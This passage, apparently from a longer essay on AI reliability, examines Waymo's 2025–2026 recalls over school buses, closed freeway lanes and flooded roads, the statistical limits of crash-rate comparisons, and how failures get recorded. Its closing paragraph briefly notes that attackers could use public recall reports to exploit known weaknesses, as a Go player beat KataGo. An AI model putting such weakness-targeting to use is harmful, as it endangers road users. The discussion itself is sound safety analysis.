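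In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software. The repair therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it, because the regulator could count incidents for almost a year after the repair, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before it. In Austin, the three extra incidents between 1 December and late January suggest a slower pace than in the autumn, though the school holidays account for part of the difference.

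Waymo says it has received no citations of this kind since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). How much this means depends on how often its cars meet school buses, which the company's chief safety officer told a local television station happens thousands of times a week. If there are 2,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations in the eight weeks before the repair was complete amount to about one in 1,300 encounters. By the rule of three, two weeks without a violation would then be enough to rule out the old rate, and twenty weeks would rule out a rate one-tenth as high. But the calculation works only if somebody records every violation, and a citation requires a witness or a camera.

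### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's next recalls followed a similar pattern. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

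The April measures had evidently not covered the situation in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and rewrote more of the software. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also gave its remote assistants more scope to intervene. All 3,871 affected cars had the update by 29 June.

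In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis in November after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that the company has no final repair and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. If those entries came after the June update, this is the second time cars have entered closed lanes after Waymo made changes to prevent it.

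Waymo's recall over flooded roads began with a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an interim remedy, with the final one still in development.

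The restriction depended on knowing where and when a flood was likely. In May, a storm in Atlanta flooded roads before the weather service had issued a warning. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes one trip in which a Waymo car got stuck in water three times, and a remote employee had to reverse it out twice. Waymo said that weather alerts were only one of the signals it used. It did not answer a question about floods not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

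Keeping cars away from floods is sensible while engineers look for a better solution, but it only makes encounters with floods less likely. A car that still meets one has the same policy that drove into the first flood. It resembles the cliff agent that trained behind a fence, except that here the company knows about the hazard.

These events also show that failures in a fleet are correlated. When every car runs the same software, a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the others that meet it. Five cars entered the Phoenix construction zones on one day, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights in December 2025, and that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark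 junctions, but they do not all share one policy.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. In December 2025 it claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians", which Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes without giving the mileage. The fewer the miles, the more of that ratio could be due to chance. Suppose human drivers injure a pedestrian once every two million miles. A fleet with one such crash in 24 million miles would have a rate twelve times lower, as would a fleet with ten in 240 million. But the 95% range for the true ratio would be about 2 to more than 400 for the first fleet, and about 6.5 to 25 for the second.

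Rarer events take far more driving to assess. If human drivers had a certain kind of fatal crash once in 100 million miles, a fleet would need about 300 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. That figure assumes that crashes are independent and that the cars stay the same, but Waymo updates its cars' software. The school-bus fault appeared with one software release, so no amount of driving with earlier versions could have revealed it.

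A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to do no harm, such as the school-bus violations, which caused no collisions. It doesn't cover driving in conditions that the company avoids, either. A fleet that stays off freeways and out of heavy rain may have fewer crashes for that reason alone, and its record is weak evidence of what would happen if a car met those conditions by accident.

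There is no control group either, because nobody sends human drivers and robotaxis through the same streets at the same moments. A comparison has to rely on a model of what a person would have done. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car struck her, causing minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo's statement that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that by the company's peer-reviewed model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Unlike the speeds of the actual car, the 14 mph figure depends on assumptions about the driver, including how soon he would have seen the child and how fast he would have been going.

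The school-bus case offers a more direct comparison, but a small one. On the Austin street where the Waymo car received the wrong answer, five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Four passed while the Waymo car was waiting, and the fifth followed it past the bus. Waymo's claim that its cars behave better around school buses than people do may therefore be true. Even so, the claim doesn't explain why its cars break the rule at all, or establish whether the next software release will make them do so more often.

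### Who records the failures

Regulators hear about crashes much more reliably than about other failures. In the United States, a standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened and filed the formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone may not prompt any such report. NHTSA's first inquiry into this problem, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), began with media reports.

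Austin has a detailed count because its school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, as School Transportation News reports. The district installed them to catch drivers who pass stopped buses, before anyone knew of a fault in Waymo's software. A district without cameras might have had just as many violations and recorded none. The number of known incidents in a city therefore depends on its recording equipment as well as on how the cars behave.

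Aviation has better records. Aircraft carry flight recorders, ground stations collect the instructions that TCAS gives, and the designers of ACAS X could replay more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered an alert. Most of those encounters were harmless, so they are useful for reducing false alarms, but they include very few in which the system has to prevent a collision.

Neither record provides much evidence about deliberate attacks. The pilots, air traffic controllers and remote assistants who gave or followed wrong instructions were trying to prevent accidents, and the storms and road works did not respond to what the cars did. An attacker could choose the place and moment where a known weakness would do the most damage. Waymo's recall reports are public, so an attacker could also read about the situations that have confused its cars, much as the Go expert learned to beat KataGo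 by studying games it had lost.
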